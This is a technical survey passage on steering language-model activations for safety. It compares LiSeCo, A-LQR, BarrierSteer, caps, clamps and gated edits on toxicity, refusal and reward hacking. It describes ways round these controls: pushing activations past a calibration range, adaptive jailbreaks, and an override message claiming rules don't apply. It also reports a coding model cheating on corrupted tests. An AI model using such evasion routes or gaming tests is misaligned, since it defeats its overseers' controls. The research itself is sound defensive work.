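AcT and LinEAS both match the distribution of each unit separately, although LinEAS trains its maps jointly across layers. They can therefore miss differences in how units vary together. For example, two units might rise together in toxic text, while in harmless text one rises as the other falls. If each unit on its own has the same distribution in both kinds of text, a unit-by-unit map changes nothing, even though a later layer could easily distinguish them.

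The Gaussian map has a version that handles this. It replaces the ratio of standard deviations with a matrix A:

h′ = m₂ + A(h − m₁)

A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average activations, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are covariance matrices, which measure how each pair of units varies together. If the two matrices are equal, A leaves h − m₁ unchanged and the map is again an addition.

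SAKE uses this full map on the last token of a prompt at the model's last layer, with a separate map for each fact. It outperformed an additive baseline, but that baseline used a single pair of prompts while SAKE used many, so the comparison doesn't show what the covariances add. The full map also needs far more data. For activations of 4,096 numbers, each covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a few hundred sentences can't determine them reliably. Rodríguez and colleagues treat units as independent to save computation and memory, and they acknowledge that this is a simplification.

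### From a population to a single token

Even a perfect match between populations is weak evidence about any one token. The map keeps tokens in order, so the most extreme harmful token becomes the most extreme token in the new distribution. How often such tokens still exceed a dangerous level depends on the distribution's tails, which a fit to a few hundred examples estimates poorly.

AcT fits its map using the spread of sentence averages, then applies it to individual tokens. Suppose that sentence averages have a standard deviation of 1 in toxic text and 0.5 in harmless text, and that tokens vary around their sentence's average with a standard deviation of 2 in both. The fitted slope is 0.5. But the tokens themselves have standard deviations of 2.24 and 2.06, so the right slope for them is about 0.92, and the fitted map reduces their spread to little more than half of what it should be.

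Fitting on individual tokens is a possible remedy. Makarov's selective map does this, but it never rescales. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted AcT on each sentence's last token. This lowered toxicity in Gemma from 0.70 to 0.47 percent, but MMLU accuracy fell from 51.9 to 48.5.

The restriction to the calibration range is a more serious problem for a safety control. AcT leaves any value outside that range unchanged, including values higher than any in the toxic examples. In the example with a range of 0 to 12, a token at 12 moves to 3, while a token at 13 stays at 13. An attacker who pushes a unit above the calibration range would therefore avoid the edit to that unit. Removing the upper limit would bring the token at 13 down to 3.5, but a token at 30 would still end up at 12, because a straight line with a positive slope has no maximum. Limiting the result would require a separate cap.

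## The case for keeping activations inside a permitted region

A transport map moves an extreme token without limiting where it ends up. With control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, the designer first specifies which activations are acceptable, and a controller then computes whatever edit brings the current activation into that set.

In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) use the idea of a permitted region to distinguish steering from control, which researchers often treat as synonyms. Steering pushes a model towards a desired outcome without guaranteeing it, while control enforces a stated constraint, with a proof that the result meets it. By these definitions, additive steering and Activation Transport are steering. A cap, floor or clamp on a projection is control, but only of that projection's value. Cheng and Amo Alonso claim control only of a model's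 activations and regard control of its behaviour as an open problem.

### The smallest edit that meets a bound

Their method, LiSeCo (short for Linear Semantic Control), defines the permitted region with a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as toxicity from an activation h. The probe's score is

score = ν(w·h)

where w is a vector of trained weights and ν is an increasing function. A common choice for ν is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. The operator chooses a minimum and a maximum score, and the region contains every activation that scores between them.

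Suppose the score is above the maximum, α. Since ν is increasing, w·h must be above the matching number u = ν⁻¹(α), and an edit θ has to bring it down to u:

w·(h + θ) = u

Many edits do this. To find the shortest, split θ into a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The second part has no effect on the score and only makes the edit longer, so the shortest edit doesn't have one. That leaves θ = cw for some number c. Substituting this gives w·h + c|w|² = u, where |w| is the length of w, and therefore

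θ = w(u − w·h)/|w|²

The same formula with the minimum score handles activations that score too low. If the score is already in range, θ is 0.

Let w be a direction v of length 1 and let ν leave its input unchanged. Then w·h is the projection p, and an activation with p above the maximum u becomes h + (u − p)v, which caps the projection at min(p, u). Setting only a minimum gives a floor, the form that activation capping takes, and setting the minimum equal to the maximum gives a fixed clamp. A one-sided limit is therefore the shortest edit that keeps a projection within its bound. The shortest edit isn't necessarily the least disruptive one, and COAST would give a different edit because it also accounts for which directions ordinary text uses.

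With a sigmoid probe, lowering the score to α means moving w·h to u = ln(α/(1 − α)). In an invented example where w has length 2 and w·h is 1, the toxicity score is 73 percent. Lowering it to 10 percent requires an edit of length 1.6, and lowering it to 1 percent requires 2.8. Each further tenfold reduction adds about 1.15, so no finite edit brings the score to zero.

### One layer at a time

This derivation covers a single layer, but LiSeCo edits many. Ideally, the controller would choose all the edits together, minimizing their total squared length while keeping every edited layer within its bound. A small edit in an early layer might then make a large one unnecessary later.

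Solving that problem means working backwards from the last layer, through functions too complicated for a formula, for every token the model generates. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore relax it by giving each layer the shortest edit that brings its incoming activation into the permitted region, without considering the effect on later layers. The total size of the edits may no longer be the smallest possible, but every edited activation is still in its region. They accept this because they wanted short edits only to keep the output close to the original text.

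Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that this approach ignores how edits spread through the model and so makes them too large. Their method, A-LQR, approximates each layer by a matrix. It then uses the linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller dating from 1960, to plan across all the layers in advance. The edit at each layer is

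θ = (β − p)Kv

where β is a target projection and K is a matrix that accounts for the effect on later layers. If K changed nothing, this would be a fixed clamp at β. But the planning weighs missed targets against the size of the edits, so A-LQR aims for β without having to reach it. Skifstad and colleagues prove a limit on how far the projection can miss. The limit depends on how much each layer departs from its matrix, which they estimated from sample runs.

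A-LQR cut toxic continuations from 4.16 to 0.18 percent in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.14 to 0.12 percent in Llama 3 8B, while MMLU accuracy changed by about a point. A simpler feedback controller, of the type that *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) applies to language models, had the same targets but no planning and left 0.80 and 0.66 percent. Planning therefore seems to help, although perplexity was slightly higher with A-LQR in both models. Making Qwen2.5-32B more truthful reduced MMLU accuracy further, from 82.8 to 75.4 percent, while its combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 55.3 to 84.7. These comparisons did not include LiSeCo, so they don't settle whether its edits are too large.

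### What LiSeCo achieved in text

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested LiSeCo on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. They tried to control toxicity, negative sentiment and whether the model wrote in English or Spanish. In the middle layers, their probes identified toxicity with about 90 percent accuracy, sentiment with just over 80 percent and language with nearly 100 percent. They applied the edits from layer 8 onwards.

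The first test used narrow target ranges, from scores near 0 to scores near 1, with the probes scoring the edited activations. The scores landed in the target range for every model and property, as expected, since the edits came from the same probes. This confirms that the formula works inside a running model, but it doesn't measure how the edits affect the text.

Cheng and Amo Alonso used separate classifiers to assess the text. Lowering the permitted score steadily lowered the share of toxic or negative continuations, so the setting gives graded control. But only language could be shifted across the full range. Even the most extreme settings left some toxic and some negative text, and toxicity changed less than sentiment. Cheng and Amo Alonso suggest that a linear probe may be able to detect a property that an edit along the same direction can't fully control.

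The choice of layers also mattered. Editing every layer from the eighth on gave an average probability of 0.987 that Llama's output was Spanish. Editing only the middle layer gave 0.783, and editing only the last layer gave 0.400. The activation meets its bound at every edited layer in all three cases, so meeting a bound at one layer may have little effect on the text.

LiSeCo's main advantage is that, on prompts that would have led to harmless text anyway, it kept toxicity and perplexity close to those of the unedited model, while adding a vector or prompting made the text less natural. But Cheng and Amo Alonso did not run capability benchmarks, so they could have missed the kind of damage that other edits did to arithmetic. LiSeCo was also weaker when the prompt already showed the unwanted property. For example, Gemma often wrote several more words of English before switching to Spanish.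 Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore recommend LiSeCo for preventing the unwanted property rather than for correcting text that already shows it, which is a drawback if an attacker writes the prompt.

They also tested the switch to Spanish on 100 samples from each of three kinds of English text unlike the calibration data. The table shows the average probability that the output was Spanish.

| Prompts | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
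|---|---|---|---|
| Like the calibration data | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.913 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.816 |
| European Parliament debates | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.607 |
| Computer code | 0.889 | 0.931 | 0.287 |

Llama and Mistral performed well, even writing code comments in Spanish. Gemma often produced another Romance language, such as Portuguese. Its probes were trained only to distinguish English from Spanish, so they may have classified Portuguese as Spanish. If so, the activations stayed in the permitted region while the model wrote in the wrong language.

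### When control would carry over to text

Cheng and Amo Alonso give a condition under which a bound on activations would also bound the text. Let f be the probe at some layer, R(h) the text that the rest of the model produces from activation h, and a the function that scores text. Theorem C.1 requires that

f(h) = a(R(h)) for every possible h

If this holds, keeping the probe's score in range keeps the text's score in range, because the two scores are always the same number.

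The condition is very demanding. A weighted sum of the activation's numbers, passed through one simple function, would have to predict the outcome of all the remaining layers everywhere in activation space, including at points that no real text reaches. Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice. Their probes were also trained to score text that the model had just read, not text that it was about to write.

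### Regions with several faces

Harmful text comes in many kinds, but a single linear probe can only divide activations with flat boundaries perpendicular to one direction. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) instead combines many linear constraints to enclose a polytope, a region with flat faces. Its method, SaP (Safety Polytope), converts activations into sparse features and then learns the faces from examples labelled only as safe or unsafe. Different faces came to detect different kinds of harm, even though the labels did not distinguish them.

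An activation outside the polytope should move to the nearest point inside. When the polytope has several faces, there is no simple formula for that point, because moving the activation back across one face can push it out through another. SaP instead searches for the point in small steps at every unsafe token and finds an approximate answer.

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that SaP's search added about 191 milliseconds per edited token on Qwen2-1.5B. Their own method, BarrierSteer, which replaces the search with a formula, added 2.4 milliseconds. It also allows the permitted region to have curved boundaries.

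### Barrier functions

BarrierSteer describes the permitted region with barriers, which are functions b(h) that are positive for safe activations, 0 at the boundary and negative outside. Tran and colleagues trained four barriers for each model, each a small neural network that reads the activation at layer 20. The training data was about 2.75 million tokens from the model's answers to 320 harmful requests under nine types of attack. A classifier labelled each whole answer, and every token took its answer's label, so even the polite opening of a harmful answer counted as unsafe.

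Engineers use such functions to keep robots and vehicles out of danger. A barrier is a control barrier function if the controller can always find an action that satisfies

rate of change of b ≥ −α·b

where α is a positive number that sets the strength. Inside the region b is positive, so it may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches 0, and it never crosses. Outside the region b is negative and the right-hand side is positive, so the system has to head back, and faster the further out it is.

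To apply this to a language model, Tran and colleagues treat the activations of successive tokens as positions of a moving object. Let h₀ be the previous token's activation and h the current one, so the natural step is h − h₀. If any barrier is negative at h, the method looks for the step u closest to the natural one that satisfies

g·u + α·b(h) ≥ 0

where g is the gradient of b, the direction in which b rises fastest. The new activation is h₀ + u. With one barrier, the LiSeCo derivation applies again with g in place of w. The correction runs along g and is just long enough to meet the condition.

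A flat barrier shows how BarrierSteer differs from a cap. For a cap at 2, the barrier is b = 2 − p. If the current token's projection is 6, b is −4, and the condition requires a projection at least 4α below the previous token's. With α = 0.1, the projection moves to 5.6 if the previous token's was also 6, and to 0.6 if it was 1. With α = 1, it moves to 2 or −3, respectively. A cap would set it to 2 every time. BarrierSteer can therefore stop short of the boundary or go well past it, and a high strength makes the overshoot worse.

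### Merging barriers, and Theorem 1

To enforce several barriers with one formula, BarrierSteer merges them into a single function:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + e^(−κb₂) + …)

B is never higher than the lowest barrier, so if B is at least 0, every barrier is at least 0. For example, with κ = 1 and barriers at 2 and 3, B is about 1.69. A larger κ brings B closer to the lowest barrier.

The edit always satisfies the barrier condition for B (Theorem 1). An activation inside the merged region therefore stays inside, and if it starts outside, the violation shrinks by a factor of at least e^α per token. The violation halves within about 7 tokens at α = 0.1 and within about 69 at α = 0.01. LiSeCo instead moves the activation into its own region immediately.

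The theorem rests on two local assumptions. The first is that the barriers are smooth, which the design of the networks ensures. The second is that activations move smoothly from one token to the next, roughly as the simple step model predicts. This is harder to accept, because the model computes each token's activation afresh and a new word can change it abruptly. Tran and colleagues defend it as an approximation that only has to hold for one step, since the method rechecks the barriers at every token. They also say that the theorem covers the region defined by the learned barriers, and that BarrierSteer offers no worst-case guarantee about text.

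Merging barriers lowers their combined value, which makes one of the results hard to interpret. The experiment used 14 barriers trained on Qwen2-1.5B, one for each category of harm. The share of harmful answers fell from 22.8 percent to an average of 4.7 percent with a single barrier, and to 0.9 percent with all 14 merged at κ = 0.01. But when 14 barriers all equal b, the merged value is b − ln(14)/κ, which is about b − 264 at this setting. Unless the barriers' values run into the hundreds, the method corrects even a slight violation as if it were an enormous one.

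At κ = 50, where B closely follows the lowest barrier, 7.6 percent of answers were harmful, more than with a single barrier. Tran and colleagues report only the harmful share for this test, and a model that produced only gibberish would probably score well. In a separate test on Gemma-2-9B with four barriers, lowering κ from 100 to 1 cut MMLU accuracy from 71.0 to 44.3 percent. Combining barriers seems to help, since enforcing all 14 separately left 1.8 percent of answers harmful, but the 0.9 percent figure may be due in large part to overly strong intervention.

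### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The main tests used 80 harmful requests that were not in the training data. The fixed attacks were the same nine types used in training. The barriers had not been trained on the adaptive attack, which adjusted its prompts while BarrierSteer was running. Each cell shows the percentage without BarrierSteer, then with it.

| Model | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | MMLU | GSM8K |
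|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, with little downside on the three larger models. With SaP, 8.0 percent of the attacks still succeeded on Gemma and 23.9 percent on Ministral. But these results measure protection against new requests disguised in familiar ways, and the adaptive attack is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

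Against that attack, the result for Gemma is weak. The success rate of 53 percent is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23 points, and it comes from the best of seven strengths. The other six gave rates of 64 to 73 percent, compared with 70 percent for the undefended model. Removing a single direction, as Arditi and colleagues do, lowered the rate to 32 percent but also lowered GSM8K accuracy by 25 points. The improvements on Ministral and Llama are much larger and more consistent between runs.

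Tran and colleagues also tested whether BarrierSteer works only because of when it intervenes. On Gemma, they used the barriers as a gate for two simpler edits. Fixed attacks still succeeded 18.2 percent of the time with a gated additive vector and 12.5 percent with gated removal of a direction, so the size and direction of the correction matter too. The additive vector was a weak baseline, however, since it had hardly any effect without the gate either, and they tried it at only one strength.

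### The price of more strength

An operator who wants more protection can raise α. These are the results for Qwen2-1.5B, in percent:

| Strength α | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.0 | 27.6 | 55.7 | 24.9 |
| 0.001 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.01 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 | 7.3 |

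At the highest strength, the adaptive attack almost never succeeds, but the model refuses three-quarters of safe prompts and loses 18 points on MMLU. The best compromise is a strength near 0.01, where the attack still succeeds one time in four.

Even the mildest setting halves GSM8K accuracy, though it barely affects anything else. The barriers may not be the cause, because adding a vector, removing a direction and SaP also lowered Qwen's accuracy to between 12 and 13 percent. The problem could instead be how the team applied edits to this model.

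The right strength also differs between models. Tran and colleagues give 0.01 as the setting for their main results, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match a strength of 0.1 in their full set of measurements. On Ministral, raising the strength α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 19.6 to 11.3 percent, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 21 to 68 percent and cut GSM8K accuracy from 62.6 to 10.3 percent.

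## Which intervention does least damage for the same effect

An operator can make any of these edits harmless by weakening it until it does almost nothing. A finding that one method preserves a model's abilities better than another therefore means little unless both changed the behaviour equally. In the reward-hacking experiments that Meek and colleagues published in October 2026, a coding model solved 82 percent of ordinary tasks with a floor along one direction and 72 percent with a vector added along the same direction. But with the floor, the model still cheated on 22 percent of the tasks it couldn't pass honestly, compared with 3 percent with the added vector, so the floor may have preserved more ability only because it changed the behaviour less.

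### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison holds either the effect or the damage fixed and measures the other. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of each method from 0 to 10 and plotted toxicity against perplexity and MMLU accuracy. They then compared the lowest toxicity each method reached while raising perplexity by at most 5 percent and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3 percent. Comparing methods at a single arbitrary strength is risky because damage can set in suddenly, as it did when O'Brien and colleagues raised a clamp on Llama from 2.5 to 3.

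A fair comparison of two operations also has to use the same direction. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested two methods of additive steering. One adds the difference between average activations, and the other, ITI, adds a vector at right angles to a classifier's boundary. Within the allowance, the difference of averages lowered toxicity in Qwen2.5 7B from 29.4 to 14.2 percent, while ITI lowered it to 18.8 percent. If one of these methods had been a cap, readers could easily have attributed the gap to the operation when it came from the vector.

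The choice of layer and tokens also matters. Gemma 2 9B solved 93 percent of Bao and colleagues' arithmetic problems without steering. Accuracy fell to 8.6 percent when they added a trained vector at every token, but only to 68.4 percent when they added one at four tokens of the prompt. Part of this gap may reflect a weaker effect, since the four-token edit also had a lower steering score, 0.49 out of 2 compared with 0.64. On Qwen2.5-32B, the four-token edit had the higher steering score, 1.04 compared with 0.75, so a weaker effect is a less likely explanation for that model.

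Finally, a fair comparison requires the same amount of tuning for each method. A method tried at ten strengths has more chances of a lucky result than one tried at three, and a method tuned on only a few examples may not be tested at its best strength.

### Addition, caps and floors on one coding model

Meek and colleagues meet most of these conditions. They used tasks from ImpossibleBench, which corrupts the tests for a programming problem so that the model can pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that detects a faulty test and returns the answer that test requires. To check the model's ability, they also gave it the original problems with working tests.

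Each form had 30 problems, and Qwen3.5-27B attempted each one twice, giving 60 runs per setting. In earlier runs, the model had cheated on 10 of the 30 impossible tasks. A run could last up to 120 turns and take three to four hours. Every edit acted at layer 35 on every token of the model's reasoning.

The team edited along three kinds of direction:

- **The hacking direction** is the difference of averages described earlier, which separates passages where the model hacks from those where it declines to.
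- **The optimised vectors** come from training. The team collected 108 passages in which the model commits to a hack, then adjusted a vector to make those sentences less likely and six honest alternatives more likely. They trained one vector for addition and a different one for capping.
- **The specification direction** comes from a written list of principles against reward hacking. The team put the list in the prompt, averaged the activations over sentences in which the model cited it, and subtracted the average for the rest of its reasoning.

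They used floors only for the specification direction, because ordinary reasoning contains no references to the list, so the edit has to introduce them. The table shows some of the 22 settings, with 90 percent confidence intervals in brackets. A run that ends without a submission counts as neither cheating nor honest.

| Edit | Cheats on impossible tasks | Submits honestly | Solves ordinary tasks |
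|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% (18–37) | 60% | 75% (65–83) |
| Specification in the prompt, no edit | 2% (0–7) | 78% | 77% (67–84) |
| Hacking direction, cap at 0 | 10% (5–18) | 67% | 75% (65–83) |
| Hacking direction, cap at −8 | 3% (1–10) | 72% | 77% (67–84) |
| Hacking direction, cap at −16 | 0% (0–4) | 85% | 73% (63–82) |
| Hacking direction, add −2 | 3% (1–10) | 80% | 72% (61–80) |
| Hacking direction, add −6 | 0% (0–4) | 78% | 77% (67–84) |
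| Optimised vector, cap at −8 | 2% (0–7) | 75% | 63% (53–73) |
| Optimised vector, add 16 | 0% (0–4) | 92% | 82% (72–88) |
| Specification direction, floor at 5 | 22% (14–32) | 50% | 82% (72–88) |
| Specification direction, floor at 16.5 | 10% (5–18) | 58% | 73% (63–82) |
| Specification direction, add 8 | 3% (1–10) | 80% | 72% (61–80) |

Caps along the hacking direction brought cheating to 3 percent or less once they were set at −8 or stricter, and the model still solved 72 to 77 percent of ordinary tasks. Addition did just as well. The closest comparison is between the cap at −8 and the addition of −6, which used the same direction, layer and tokens. The model solved 77 percent of ordinary tasks with either, and cheated in two of 60 runs with the cap and in none with addition.

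No floor reduced cheating as much as addition along the same direction did. Even with the highest floor, the model still cheated in 10 percent of runs. The table therefore can't show which method would do less damage at equal effect. The best result came from adding an optimised vector, which eliminated cheating and raised the share of solved tasks to 82 percent.

### What 60 runs can settle

The 82 percent figure is probably high by chance. The team tried the additive optimised vector at three strengths, and the model solved 77, 82 and 72 percent of tasks. If all three strengths were equally good, the best result would on average be about 5 points above the true rate, and 82 is 5 points above the average of the three.

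The same caution applies to nearly every difference in the last column. With 60 runs per setting, a test reliably detects only differences of more than about 20 points. If all 22 settings had the same true rate of about 74 percent, their results would vary by chance with a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, and the actual figure is about 5. Reusing the same 30 problems makes the chance variation somewhat smaller than this, so real differences may exist, but the results don't show which settings are better.

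Pooled across settings, the model solved 75 percent of tasks with caps along the hacking direction and 72 percent with additions, which is no clear difference. With the optimised vectors, the pooled figures were 66 percent with caps and 77 percent with additions, over 180 runs each. This gap is less likely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that capping itself does more damage. The team trained a separate vector for each operation, with different training settings, so the one trained for capping may simply be worse.

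Meek and colleagues expected caps to have the advantage because a cap makes smaller edits, leaves some tokens unchanged and keeps the projection within a known range. To compare the sizes of the edits, they measured each one relative to how much activations normally vary in that direction, counted unchanged tokens as zero and averaged over all tokens. They report that capping disturbs activations less than uniform addition, which may well be right, but the smaller disturbance did not produce a measurable gain in solved tasks.

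A second test used 309 prompts from *School of Reward Hacks*, a collection of mostly everyday writing tasks that a model can game. Cheating fell from 42 percent without steering to 18 percent with the strictest optimised cap, and to 12 percent with an optimised vector added at a strength of 24. With the cap, 8 percent of answers were broken, compared with 6 percent with the added vector. Addition therefore reduced cheating somewhat more without doing more damage, although each operation again used its own vector.

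Floors looked better here than on the coding tasks. With the specification floor, 30 percent of answers still involved cheating, compared with 27 to 29 percent for addition along the same direction. Floors may therefore have done poorly on the coding tasks because they were set too low.

These results weaken but don't refute the claim that caps do less damage for the same effect, because both ability tests used tasks that tend to elicit cheating. A cap's advantage should appear mainly in other text, where the projection seldom reaches the threshold but addition still changes the activations at every token. To find out whether a cap does less damage, an operator would need to test both edits on translation, conversation and medical questions.

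### Clamping against adding a feature

Two experiments on sparse autoencoder features gave conflicting results about whether to add or clamp. One was an open-source recreation of Golden Gate Claude that used an Eiffel Tower feature instead of the bridge. The experimenters added the feature's decoder vector to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 and found that the best strength was about half the length of a typical activation at that layer. Weaker additions had little effect, and stronger ones soon made the model repeat itself.

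A language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for referring to the tower, following the instruction and reading fluently. With addition, the scores averaged 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78, in that order, on 400 prompts. Clamping the feature at the same strength raised the tower score without lowering the other two.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used the same three scores to compare steering methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and found clamping less effective than addition. Their benchmark covers hundreds of concepts, while the Eiffel Tower result covers one. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

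overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept often. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5.

Clamping a rare feature on is the same as additive steering except at the few tokens where the feature is already active, so the two edits differ only after the model has started to write about the tower. At those tokens, addition raises the feature further, while the clamp holds it at a set value. The clamp could therefore prevent an excessive push, but this difference doesn't explain why Gemma would do worse with a clamp.

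The quality of the feature is a more promising explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamped features of Gemma 2 9B and got much better results than Wu and colleagues had reported for features. They matched features to tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users label their posts with tags such as "baseball". A feature matched a tag if it was often active in posts with that tag and seldom in others. They also removed features that had little influence on the model's output, and used 20 instructions to choose a separate clamp value for each remaining feature. In AxBench, only five instructions were available for choosing the strength.

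With these features, clamping came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, on several of the sites. Jørgensen and Hansen also clamped 100 randomly chosen features under their published, automatically generated labels, and these scored about as low as features had in the original benchmark. Both tests used clamping, so the improvement must have come from the choice of features and their labels. Some of the improvement came from simpler concepts, because prompting also scored higher with the new labels. But simpler concepts alone would not explain why clamping nearly caught up with prompting on the score for including the concept.

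Clamping can therefore work on Gemma. The Eiffel Tower feature was also hand-picked, as the only clear match at its layer. However, Jørgensen and Hansen did not try adding their features, so addition might have improved just as much. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to add and clamp the same well-chosen features, tuning the strength separately for each method. The existing results suggest that which feature is used matters more than whether it is added or clamped.

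Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering, even with good features, as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for production.

### How prompting compares

None of these edits is worth its side effects if an instruction in the prompt works as well. In AxBench, the average score was 0.894 out of 2 for prompting and 0.543 for ReFT-r1, which trains a steering vector on examples. It was 0.239 for the difference of averages and 0.165 for sparse autoencoder features. The gap was similar in the Eiffel Tower experiment, where a prompt scored 1.67 and addition scored 0.44.

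Trained vectors have since caught up with prompting on this benchmark. The best four-token vectors of Bao and colleagues scored 0.803 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.698 for prompting, and 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 1.060. Prompting stayed ahead on Gemma 2 9B, with 1.075 compared with 0.905. However, bringing a topic into a reply is easy to ask for, and these tests don't include users who object, even though a safety control has to work against them.

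On the coding tasks, the written specification prevented cheating and preserved ability as well as any edit did. Meek and colleagues then added a statement to the user's message, written as if from the task's owner, that the only goal was to pass the tests and that any rule in the way did not apply. This undid most of the improvement. They see this as a reason to prefer steering, but they did not test a steered model with the same message, so they have shown only that the prompt is fragile.

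Bao and colleagues compared prompting with adding vectors to the activations by telling the model to avoid the concept it was supposed to mention. Prompting was the easiest to override, and vectors added at every token were the hardest. The same may not hold for cheating or refusal, but this is the best evidence here for accepting the side effects of an edit.

### Acting only when the trait is present

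Caps, floors and additions differ in when they act and in what they do. A cap at t is exactly a fixed clamp to t, gated to act only when the projection exceeds t. A clamp that acts only on an active feature is gated in the same way. If a cap does less damage than a clamp or an addition, the gate may be the entire reason. For example, O'Brien and colleagues found that their refusal clamp did far less harm when they applied it only to prompts that a classifier had flagged.

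Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, put a gate on additive steering early on. Their method, CAST, uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v produces refusal, and the condition vector c indicates the kind of prompt that calls for it. The edit is

h′ = h + g·α·v

where α is the strength and g is 1 if the prompt matches the condition and 0 otherwise. To decide, the method computes the cosine similarity between the activation and its own projection onto c, and compares it with a threshold. Once the gate opens, the method adds the vector at every later step of the reply.

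The team computed the condition vector from 4,050 generated prompts covering 45 kinds of harm, paired with harmless instructions. The team then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. In one example, a small Qwen model with an ungated refusal vector refused to name two countries that use the euro. With the gate, it answered that question but still refused to write a story romanticising suicide. An operator can also combine conditions, or reverse one so that a legal assistant refuses everything except legal questions.

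CAST's gate is either open or closed for a whole reply. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues instead adjust the strength at every token and layer. Their method, DSAS, blends the original activation h with the edited one, T(h):

h′ = (1 − g)·h + g·T(h)

Here g is a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the activation comes from unwanted text. The team trained one classifier per layer on just 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. Because T can be any edit, they could gate several methods in the same way. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations when each method stays within the shared limit on lost ability, first with the edit always on, then with the gate.

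| Edit | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Adding the difference of averages | 13.7 → 8.6 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 14.2 → 9.8 |
| Adding a classifier's direction (ITI) | 16.5 → 11.8 | 7.0 → 3.2 | 18.8 → 13.8 |
| Linear maps (LinEAS) | 9.8 → 4.0 | 6.5 → 2.3 | 15.6 → 12.8 |

The gate helped in all nine cases, by 4 points on average. It leaves harmless text alone, so the operator can edit toxic text more strongly without exceeding the allowance. CAST reached 11.5, 14.1 and 11.1 percent on the three models, which is better than always-on addition for the two Qwen models but much worse for Gemma. A gate therefore does not guarantee a better tradeoff.

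The edits still performed differently with the gate in place. LinEAS's linear maps beat both kinds of addition on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma, but adding the difference of averages was best on Qwen2.5 7B. LinEAS trains all its maps together, while the two additive methods compute each layer's vector separately, so its results may reflect the training more than the operation. On Qwen2.5 7B, changing only the vector, from the difference of averages to ITI's, affected the results nearly as much as adding the gate did.

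The test was also easy for the gate. It measured lost ability on Wikipedia text and exam questions, which look nothing like prompts written to provoke toxic replies. A history of racist propaganda or a victim's account of abuse would be harder to distinguish from those prompts. When a classifier can't tell the two kinds of text apart, its output stays near one half, and every token gets about half the edit.

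### The same gate in front of every operation

When an edit is gated, its effect on the tokens that pass the gate still depends on the operation. In the invented example from the beginning, projections centre on 0 for ordinary text and 6 for harmful text. Suppose every edit has the same gate and applies only when the projection exceeds 2. The table includes an ordinary token at 2.5, which triggers the edit by mistake.

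| Operation behind the gate | Ordinary, 0 | Ordinary, 2.5 | Harmful, 4 | Harmful, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add −6 | 0 | −3.5 | −2 | 4 |
| Clamp to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap at 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear map 0.5(p − 6) | 0 | −1.75 | −1 | 2 |

For the typical ordinary token, the choice of operation no longer matters, since none of the edits touches it.

The operations still differ when the gate opens by mistake, because the cap moves the token by only 0.5 while addition moves it by 6. They also differ when a token is extreme, because addition leaves it at 4 while the clamp and the cap bring it down to a fixed level. An operator can therefore choose almost any operation only if the gate is accurate and the attacks are mild. The test of gated edits in BarrierSteer is consistent with this, since a fixed vector behind the same gate stopped hardly any attacks.

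### An experiment that would separate the two causes

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues come closest to separating the operation from the gate, but they did not test clamps or caps. Meek and colleagues tested addition and caps along one direction, but not gated addition. A complete experiment would test every operation with every gate.

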